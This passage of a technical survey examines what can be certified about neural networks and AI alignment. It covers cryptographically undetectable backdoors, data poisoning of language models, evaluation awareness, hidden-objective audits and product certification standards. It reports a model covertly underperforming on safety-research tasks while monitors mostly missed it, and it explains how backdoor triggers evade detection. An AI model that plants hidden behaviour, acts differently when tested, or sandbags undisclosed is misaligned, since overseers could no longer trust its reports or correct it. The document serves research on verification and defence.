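|P(A accepts a model from Train) − P(A accepts a model from Backdoor)| ≤ a negligible amount

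"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a security parameter that the developer can raise to make the backdoor harder to detect. "Negligible" means that, for every constant c, the difference stays below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

If a backdoor is undetectable, a test that accepts 99% of honestly trained models also accepts almost exactly 99% of backdoored ones, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is clean. This definition of undetectable covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet. Measuring accuracy is one such test, so the backdoored model must be practically as accurate as an honest one.

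### The black-box and white-box theorems

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can distinguish it from a model without the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a developer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

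Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. However, an assessor who has the weights might notice the part of the network that checks for the trigger, so the theorem does not rule out white-box detection of the backdoor.

White-box undetectability means that no efficient test can distinguish the models, even with access to their full architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. For a network with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For a network with ReLU units, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of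 detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

In both cases, the developer runs the standard training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. A proof that the developer followed the training procedure would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the developer chose the random numbers.

These white-box results are much narrower than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they require weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained network does not have. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can recover the key by subtraction.

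### Deeper networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the white-box results to any training method, but they assume that the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and a developer might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. The extension to language models also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

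This form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The result also does not cover a network released as ordinary weights, so an assessor could refuse to certify obfuscated models.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies deep networks whose first layer compresses n input values into m using fixed random weights. The developer can train the later layers, as long as those layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's input values must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

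The backdoor is a secret list z of +1s and −1s. Adding z to any input barely changes the output, although z would normally have a much larger effect. Someone who knows z could use it to make a sensitive system miss a change it should have detected.

Even with unlimited computing power, no test can separate backdoored from honest models by more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This limit is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it is useful only when the first layer compresses its input heavily. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives 0.57. The theorem therefore offers little assurance that this backdoor would go unnoticed, and they leave the exact calculation to future work.

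Honestly trained networks of this kind almost always contain such lists too, but nobody can feasibly find them from the weights. A dishonest developer differs from an honest one only in knowing a list. The claim that the model has no backdoor is therefore partly a claim about what the developer knows, which an assessor cannot determine by examining the weights.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also covers these classifiers, and describes earlier work that built a backdoor from cryptographic functions inside a transformer language model. Nobody with limited computing power could trigger that backdoor without the key, even if they had the weights, but the construction was not fully white-box undetectable. None of these results proves that a backdoor in an ordinary,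 unobfuscated language model could escape every efficient white-box test, or gives the assessor a test that is sure to find one.

### Guarantees that still hold

A certificate can still cover claims that are true whether or not the model has a backdoor. For example, a bound on a loan classifier's error rate, computed from a sample of ordinary applications, is still valid for ordinary applications, but it does not cover applicants who paid someone to help them activate a backdoor.

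If a sound verifier proves that a network gives the same label to every input within ε of an image, no trigger that keeps the image within that distance can change the label. This assumes that the proof covers the arithmetic of the deployed network. A trigger that requires a larger change to the image could still work.

The white-box theorems limit how often such proofs can succeed. If every input to a backdoored network has a trigger within distance ε, a sound verifier can never prove that the label is constant within that distance. An efficient verifier must also return "unknown" for almost all honest networks from the same training program, because otherwise its proofs would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) call their result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

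Self-proving models, such as the one that computes the greatest common divisor, avoid this problem because their verifier rejects wrong answers even when a backdoor produces them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, argue that a customer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists, much as people wash their hands without testing them for germs. One of their methods works when the correct answer is close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, which may contain a trigger, the customer does the following:

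1. Draw two random points on a straight line with x*, using a procedure that makes each point, taken alone, uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
2. Query the model at those two points, but not at x*.
3. Draw a line through the two answers and read off its value at x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median result.

If the model is accurate enough on 99% of inputs, both queries give accurate answers at least 98% of the time. With 15 repetitions, the chance that more than half include an inaccurate answer is below 2 in 10 billion. The developer cannot corrupt many more of the queried points without reducing the model's overall accuracy, which the customer can measure.

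The method needs only black-box access, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables n. Learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of labeled examples at least proportional to n.

But extending the line to x* magnifies errors. The theorem allows for a factor of 20n, so with 1,000 variables, a prediction accurate to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. A similar method works for polynomials, but its errors grow quickly with the degree. Another method produces an entire clean model when the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree.

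All these methods assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set and that the correct labels have the required mathematical form. Photographs and human language are not uniformly distributed, so the theorems do not cover a typical image classifier or language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real systems.

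They also show that no such method can always take fewer resources than learning a new model, because if labels follow no pattern, correct answers for some inputs give no information about the others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a different setting, in which the trigger is chosen at random. It finds that defense can take less computation than learning, but is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

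Randomised smoothing gives more limited protection. The 2022 paper shows that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input can neutralise triggers that are much smaller than the noise. But a developer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. The developer could also corrupt the answers throughout the area around one chosen input, so that the smoothed model gives a stable but wrong answer there.

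### Hidden behavior from training data

An honest developer can also release a model with hidden behavior, because the behavior may come from the training data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that made models more favorable toward Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The strongest defenses tested had little effect. The attack did not work for every pair of subjects, and the researchers could not make models more favorable toward Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism.

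The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. Earlier work had found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered, so an assessor cannot yet rely on either the share or the absolute number as a safe limit.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who control only the data. It considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker can plant such a backdoor only if the training program learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. An assessor with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same program and recover a working copy of the rule, so the attacker could not plant a rule too hard for that assessor to learn.

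Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This result is most useful after an incident or a red team has revealed some triggers, because the assessor needs examples of them to reconstruct the backdoor's rule. It does not show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

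### When the assessor controls training

An assessor who controls training can certify more about where a model came from. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that the developer could prove that it ran an agreed training program with random numbers that the assessor supplied. A group of servers could instead generate the numbers together, which would be safe if at least one server was honest. The developer should commit to the program and the data before seeing the numbers, so that it cannot adapt either.

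For the networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues, the assessor could generate the random first layer. Lists that barely change the output would still exist, but the developer could not feasibly find one.

This approach works best when the developer supplies only computing power. If the developer also supplies expertise, it may choose the program and data, and the assessor must then judge whether those choices are safe. Full proofs of training are also impractical for large networks, so the assessor would probably have to run or closely supervise the training.

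| Claim | Black-box access | Access to the weights | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in a small input region | Certifiable only if the assessor can test every input in the region | Certifiable if a verifier finds a proof | Certifiable if a verifier finds a proof |
| The developer planted no backdoor | Not certifiable in general | Not certifiable for networks covered by the white-box theorems; no general method for others | Certifiable if the assessor controls the program, data and random numbers and trusts the data |
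| No hidden behavior from any cause | Not certifiable in general | Not certifiable beyond what a verifier can prove | Not certifiable from the training procedure alone, since the training data can itself produce hidden behavior |

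## Which alignment claims can be certified

An assessor cannot certify that a model is free of hidden behavior, whatever its cause. The claim that a model is aligned is even broader, since it normally means that the model acts as people intend, or according to human values, wherever they use it. Someone has to divide that claim into narrower ones before an assessor can examine it, and the narrower claims need different kinds of evidence.

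### What the model should be aligned with

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target. A user's intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or an outcome the user would have approved of, and nobody can observe it directly. Unless someone specifies in advance what "intention" means, people can later call almost any harmful outcome unintended, and nobody can test for misalignment.

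In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system invents the Transformer architecture in 2000. Based on what people knew then, the system acted as intended. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same act would count as misaligned under a standard based on outcomes. Großmann prefers the standard in negligence law, which is based on what people could have known at the time of the action.

Fixing the target in advance raises other problems. People disagree about values, and their behavior is incomplete evidence of what they want. The effects of an action may depend on facts nobody knows yet. For instance, helping to optimise a protein for a drug may be harmless today but dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding mechanism. Values also change over time, and widespread use of AI may help change them.

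Even narrow goals involve contested choices. Researchers who reduced gender bias in a language system had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

Großmann points out that a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process requires someone to define a fair process. Certification is still possible, because a developer can publish a dated set of rules and an assessor can test compliance with that version without deciding whether the rules are good. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Großmann's objection is much stronger against a certificate of alignment with only "human values", because two competent assessors could disagree about the same model without either making a mistake.

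Großmann adds that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together, for example through competition or feedback loops. Certificates for single models do not cover such interactions.

### Four narrower claims

An assessor could replace "this model is aligned" with four claims.

| Claim | Relevant evidence | What an assessor could certify |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows published rules on a stated distribution of prompts | Random tests and a judge | An upper limit on the rate of violations, at a stated confidence level |
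| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Comparisons that change only the signs of a test | A limit on the difference for the signs compared |
| It has no hidden aim | Analysis of its internal values and training data, and searches by auditors | That auditors with a measured success rate on planted aims found none |
| It will keep these properties after further training | Tests of each new version, or limits on permitted changes | Each version separately, or a defined family of changes |

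### Following the rules in tests

Whether a model follows published rules is an ordinary sampling problem, and the resulting limit on violations holds only for the distribution tested.

Developers' safety claims often omit this condition. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, examines several of them, including OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure for OpenAI's internal test prompts but notes that it sets no limit on behavior outside them.

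A model can also improve on a type of test without improving more widely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a different task from facing a dilemma itself, cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero.

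Fresh test cases would probably not have revealed the problem. They expose a model that has memorised particular questions, but training on similar cases can really improve a model's performance on that type of case, including new ones. The assessor therefore needs tests that differ in kind from the training data, and needs to know what that data contained to design them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must provide evidence that hazardous behavior is absent, even under conditions the evaluation did not include. It treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%, because the claim has to rule out such failures.

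### Behaving the same when unobserved

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what an assessor can infer about a model whose behavior may depend on signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this dependence evaluation awareness. A model can show it without intending to deceive, for example by responding differently to formatting that happens to be common in test prompts.

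In Santos-Grueiro's framework, an evaluation regime E is a test procedure that can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave in every possible history, inside and outside the tests. It gives each action a the probability:

π_θ(a | h, z)

Here h is the interaction so far, and z is other information available to the model that correlates with being tested. The theorem makes three assumptions:

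- The assessor observes behavior only in histories from H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behavior depends on z.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give identical behavior in H_E but different behavior elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test within E can distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of any test history is the product of the probabilities of the assessor's messages and the model's actions. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so every test history is equally likely under both. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability, and calls the theorem a non-identifiability result because the data are not enough to determine which hypothesis is true.

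The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem would also hold for a model that ignored signs of testing but behaved differently on untested inputs. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because a model may respond differently in use even to a message the assessor has tested.

Santos-Grueiro gives a numerical example with simulated agents that must reach a goal without touching lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava, but in simulated use they are there only half the time. A careful agent avoids the lava either way, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed nine times and the conditional agent eight times. In simulated use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%. From the test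 results, the Clopper–Pearson method would have given an upper limit of about 0.014% on the conditional agent's failure rate.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model gave the correct label every time when the announcements were worded as in training, but only 15.9% of the time when they were reworded.

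Santos-Grueiro's theorem is conditional, and an assessor might be able to identify the right hypothesis among a much more restricted class of models. The experiment shows that a language model can contain such a switch, but not that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good test results imply deception, that tests are useless or that benchmarks fail to measure performance under their own conditions.

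### How much the signs of a test matter

The same framework gives a condition under which test results would carry over to use. Let R be the regime, either testing or use, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R, and it is zero if testing and use look exactly alike. Let V be the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any set of actions. Then:

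V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

The information is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If it were at most 0.0002 nats, V would be at most 2 percentage points, so a model that failed in 1% of tests would fail in at most 3% of uses. Bounding the rate of rare failures would require tests that are much harder to distinguish from real use. To keep V below 1 in a million, the information would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats.

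An assessor can reduce the information that distinguishes tests from real use by using real customers' prompts as tests, but proving an upper limit on that information is much harder. Even if the assessor's best classifier cannot tell test prompts from real ones, the model may respond to a difference the classifier missed.

Großmann cites two studies that directly measured effects of evaluation awareness. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that awareness of a test can make a model look safer than it is. Kale and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents have been told, or can tell, that someone is observing them.

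Behavior can also depend on a task's stated purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) compared matched coding tasks described as either safety research or AI capabilities research. Its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The model did not disclose the weaker work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

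The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The problem for an assessor is that the model neither refused nor did its best, so its results understated what it could do.

Comparisons of this kind are the most direct evidence about consistency. An assessor needs only about 400 independent items under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16%, but has to think of the right comparison. The description of the task caused this gap, so a test that varied only whether the model appeared to be under observation could have missed it.

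### Finding a hidden aim in a simple agent

A hidden aim is an objective that the developer did not intend and that ordinary tests do not reveal. In some simple systems, an assessor can rule one out with a few questions.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of driving test for robots. They represent a person's values by a reward R(s) for each state s of the environment. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward, by the person's standards, that any robot could expect from s onward, and let V^π(s) be the total expected from a robot with policy π. The robot is ε-aligned if:

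V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Exact alignment means that ε is zero. Two assumptions make this testable. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses actions that maximise some reward of its own. The second is that the person's reward and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same known features, such as the color of the square the robot stands on. A short list of weights, w′, then describes the robot's reward, and each answer narrows down what those weights can be.

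Suppose a robot prefers a route over two white squares to one over a white square and a blue square, when the routes are otherwise equal. If w and b are its weights for white and blue, then 2w > w + b, so w > b. In one of the paper's examples, the person assigns +50 to a green goal, −1 to white squares and −50 to blue water. Two such questions are enough to verify any rational robot in that environment. The first is whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

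For larger problems, the test is a list of inequalities that the weights w′ must satisfy. Each compares the features that follow from a best action with those that follow from a worse one. The inequalities must be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would be indifferent among all actions. It could behave perfectly during a test and differently afterward, and still be rational throughout. Brown and colleagues therefore conclude that watching a robot's actions cannot verify exact alignment.

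If an assessor can design the test environments and read the robot's entire policy in each, two environments are enough to determine whether the robot is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. The available actions and their effects may differ between environments.

They also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. When a program with a known reward stood in for the person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these had only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

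These results do not carry over to a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features that could matter to it. An aim that depends on a missing feature would go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complex and that a neural network can learn them, but the assessor would still have to show that the list was good enough. The tests also assume that the robot's answers reflect its real preferences. A model with a hidden aim might give whatever answers were needed to pass.

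### Audits with access to the weights

Santos-Grueiro suggests adding the model's internal activations to the evidence. Two models that give identical answers in every test may calculate them differently, and an assessor who sees a systematic difference in the activations can tell the models apart. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can give a reliable guarantee.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover an aim planted in a language model. The researchers taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score responses during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model,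 did not. Successful methods included analysing internal features, searching the training data and provoking revealing responses.

The experiment shows that access can matter a great deal, but it is too small to establish a reliable detection rate. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in three attempts would support a success rate of at least 37%, at 95% confidence, and only for this model and this aim. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters because a dishonest developer could withhold the revealing part of the data.

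To support a certificate, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many models and many kinds of planted aim. They would also have to include some models with no planted aim, to measure false alarms. The resulting detection rate would apply to aims like the planted ones, but not necessarily to an aim that arose during ordinary training or one that a developer had designed to resist the auditors' methods.

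Auditors who find a hidden aim can prove that the model is misaligned if they confirm the aim by experiment. If they find nothing, the assessor can certify only which methods they used, what access they had and how often those methods work on known cases.

### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that no amount of access would be enough to certify alignment, because alignment is undecidable. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

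The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then performs an unsafe action. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to highly capable AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) replies that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas an engineer wants to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy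 to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by assuming that a superintelligent system could run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, so that verifying the system would mean verifying all of them. CSER answers that engineers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs, and could write its code to be easier to check. This reply refutes the claim that safety proofs are impossible in principle. It is less useful to an assessor whose client has already trained a large network without making it checkable, and CSER accepts that the behavior of complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

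Another common reply is that real models are finite, so questions about them are decidable in principle. Agarwal agrees that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed context length and limited numerical precision, but says the remaining obstacle is that networks are hard to verify.

### Designing a system that an assessor can check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary models and propose building systems that always halt. A single pass through a network always halts because it takes a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, a program could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each result with a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i.

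They also describe a cheaper method that avoids checking the network at all:

1. Run the model on the input i to obtain an output o.
2. Calculate J(i, o).
3. Release o if the judge returns "true", and otherwise release a default response that the judge accepts.

Every released output then satisfies the judge by construction. The proof works for any model that always stops, and it doesn't require knowing the model's weights. But as with the harm classifier described earlier, the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues deliberately do not define a good judge. The guarantee is useful where people can specify the judge exactly, as with limits on a dose or a motor's speed.

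Agents complicate the design because they run a model repeatedly and may not stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The judge would also have to evaluate sequences of actions, since actions that are acceptable individually can have an unacceptable combined effect.

If a system is guaranteed to stop, its properties are decidable, but checking them may still be impractical. Melo and colleagues point out that examining all of a computer's possible states requires a much larger computer. They suggest designing systems with around 2^80 states to check instead of 2^1,000,000, and with few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to study each one.

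Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general procedure can certify safety across all possible hardware configurations, but accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, though the check may take too long to be practical. A certificate covers only one model and its configuration, so it needs only this narrower kind of check.

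The same paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms leaves some statements unprovable if a program can list the axioms and they are strong enough for arithmetic. Some AI systems could therefore be safe even though their safety cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. This does not show that the safety of any particular system is unprovable from those axioms.

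### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Any two of these properties are possible together. A slow exact verifier such as Reluplex is sound and complete, and proofs over limited regions can be sound and tractable. A proxy score for alignment can be tractable and pass every aligned model, but it may also pass misaligned ones.

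For ReLU networks, part of the trilemma follows from the difficulty of verification, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Agarwal adds a statistical argument meant to hold even if that assumption is false. A tractable verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned model may agree on all of them.

Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 when x is greater than θ, for x between 0 and 1. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06, so queries outside that small interval cannot distinguish them.

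However, an assessor who knows the limit can query x = 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so one query settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of missed cases avoids this by placing the limit after the verifier has chosen its queries, but a certificate must state its limit in advance. An assessor with the weights could read θ directly. The statistical argument therefore applies to black-box tests of complex models, where secret triggers pose the same problem, but not to verifiers that read the weights.

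Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region but not for the largest boxes. Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the trilemma. A more likely explanation for the failure on the largest boxes is that interval bounds are loose, since complete verifiers have settled claims about much larger networks.

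*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a broader argument against learned safety. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule for acting well, but the paper argues that making a model safe requires examples that only such a list could supply. Trained models regularly handle cases their examples did not include, so an incomplete set of examples can still produce good behavior. The argument is a reason not to infer perfect behavior from training alone, but it does not rule out measuring or proving something about the finished model.

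### Staying aligned after further training

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). Under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. One condition is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method lets an assessor predict whether a system's next version will be safe, even if the assessor knows that the current one is. If so, a lasting certificate would be possible only for a system whose behavior had stopped changing.

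One of the paper's examples shows that this conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a version that can answer only the input 0. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that every safe program will become unsafe. Whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with is undecidable, but an assessor who has certified a particular program already knows that it was safe.

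For some other rules, the prediction is undecidable. Suppose the new version ignores its input and searches for the first number to which the old version answered 0. No general method can determine whether that search will end, even if the old version answered every input. But this result is also about arbitrary programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if the developer restricts a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this would somewhat limit its ability to improve.

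Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a more capable AI supervise each version, but objects that the supervisor would itself need a supervisor, and so on. This is a serious problem if the assessor has to trust the supervisor's judgment, but much less so if the supervisor produces a proof that a simple program can check. Such a proof is possible only for a property that can be stated mathematically.

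For a language model, further training changes the weights, so the commitment no longer matches and the certificate should lapse until an assessor has tested the new version. In OpenAI's results, for example, the gap between the two descriptions of the coding tasks grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, so a certificate based on an early version would not have described the final model. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the growth.

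An assessor could instead certify a defined family of changes, such as fine-tuning on random samples from an approved dataset. If the assessor fine-tuned 59 copies of the model this way and none broke the rules, the assessor could be 95% confident that at most 5% of such changes would produce a model that breaks them. Each copy would need a full set of tests, and the result would not cover training on other data.

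## What product certification schemes certify

Companies and regulators that want assurance about a neural network today mostly use certification schemes built for other products, or new schemes modeled on them. Many of these schemes use evidence about how the developer worked in place of evidence about what the model does.

### How a certification body works

The international standard ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The requirements for the products themselves come from a scheme, not from the standard. A scheme is a set of rules that defines the type of product, the requirements it must meet and the evidence the body must gather.

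A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, first checks that the certification body is competent to apply the scheme and is impartial. For example, a certification body may not design the products it certifies or advise its clients about them. A typical certification then runs as follows:

1. The developer applies and identifies the product.
2. The body evaluates the product by testing, inspection or audit.
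3. Someone who took no part in the evaluation reviews the evidence and decides.
4. The body issues a certificate, often with permission to use a mark.
5. If the scheme provides for surveillance, the body repeats part of the evaluation at intervals.
6. The body suspends or withdraws the certificate if the product no longer conforms.

Accreditation shows that a certification body can apply a scheme, but not that the scheme is demanding. An accredited body could certify a model under a scheme that requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, on fresh cases from a stated source, or under one that requires only a written test report.

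Surveillance also has a different purpose for software. For a kettle, the certification body checks that the factory still makes the kettle it tested. Copies of a model are identical, and a hash can confirm this. But the developer may replace the model every few weeks, so the scheme has to specify which changes require a new evaluation.

### Certifying the organisation instead of the model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It chooses its controls from a list, adds others if necessary and justifies any it leaves out.

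Bodies that certify an organisation's management system are covered by ISO/IEC 17021-1 rather than ISO/IEC 17065, which is for product certification. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know. Certification normally runs in three-year cycles with an audit every year.

The auditor checks whether the organisation has the required procedures and follows them. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could find that its model gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases, record and accept that risk, and keep its certificate. One certificate can also cover work on dozens of models, including some that do not exist yet when the auditor visits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified.

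A good management system probably makes serious failures less likely, and an auditor may find that a developer skipped its own tests. But the certificate does not guarantee a maximum failure rate for any particular model.

### Aviation's target of one in a billion

Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure, such as one that would destroy an airliner, to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In their guidance, they derive the figure from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

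Engineers show that a design meets the target by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method works for parts that break at random, but not for software, because two channels running the same program have the same bugs and can fail together. Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can test a program for long enough to demonstrate such a low failure rate.

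In aviation, the severity of a failure determines how carefully developers must work. Levy and Perl explain that engineers use a guideline called ARP 4754 to determine how critical each function is, and the software must then satisfy the standard DO-178. Under the current version, DO-178C, software that could cause a catastrophic failure is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26. The objectives cover matters such as written requirements, reviews, requirements-based tests and change control. For 30 of the Level A objectives, the person who verifies the work must be independent of the person who did it.

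DO-178C warns that a software level is not a failure rate and that engineers cannot use it as one in safety calculations. The authority approves the software as part of an aircraft or equipment, not separately. The target of 10⁻⁹ applies to the failure of an aircraft function, and the authority accepts compliance with DO-178C's objectives in place of a failure rate for the software.

Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from one sensor. The program did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Process evidence of this kind can show that a program meets its requirements,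 but not that the requirements are safe, which needs a separate analysis.

### Why learned weights break the chain from requirement to code

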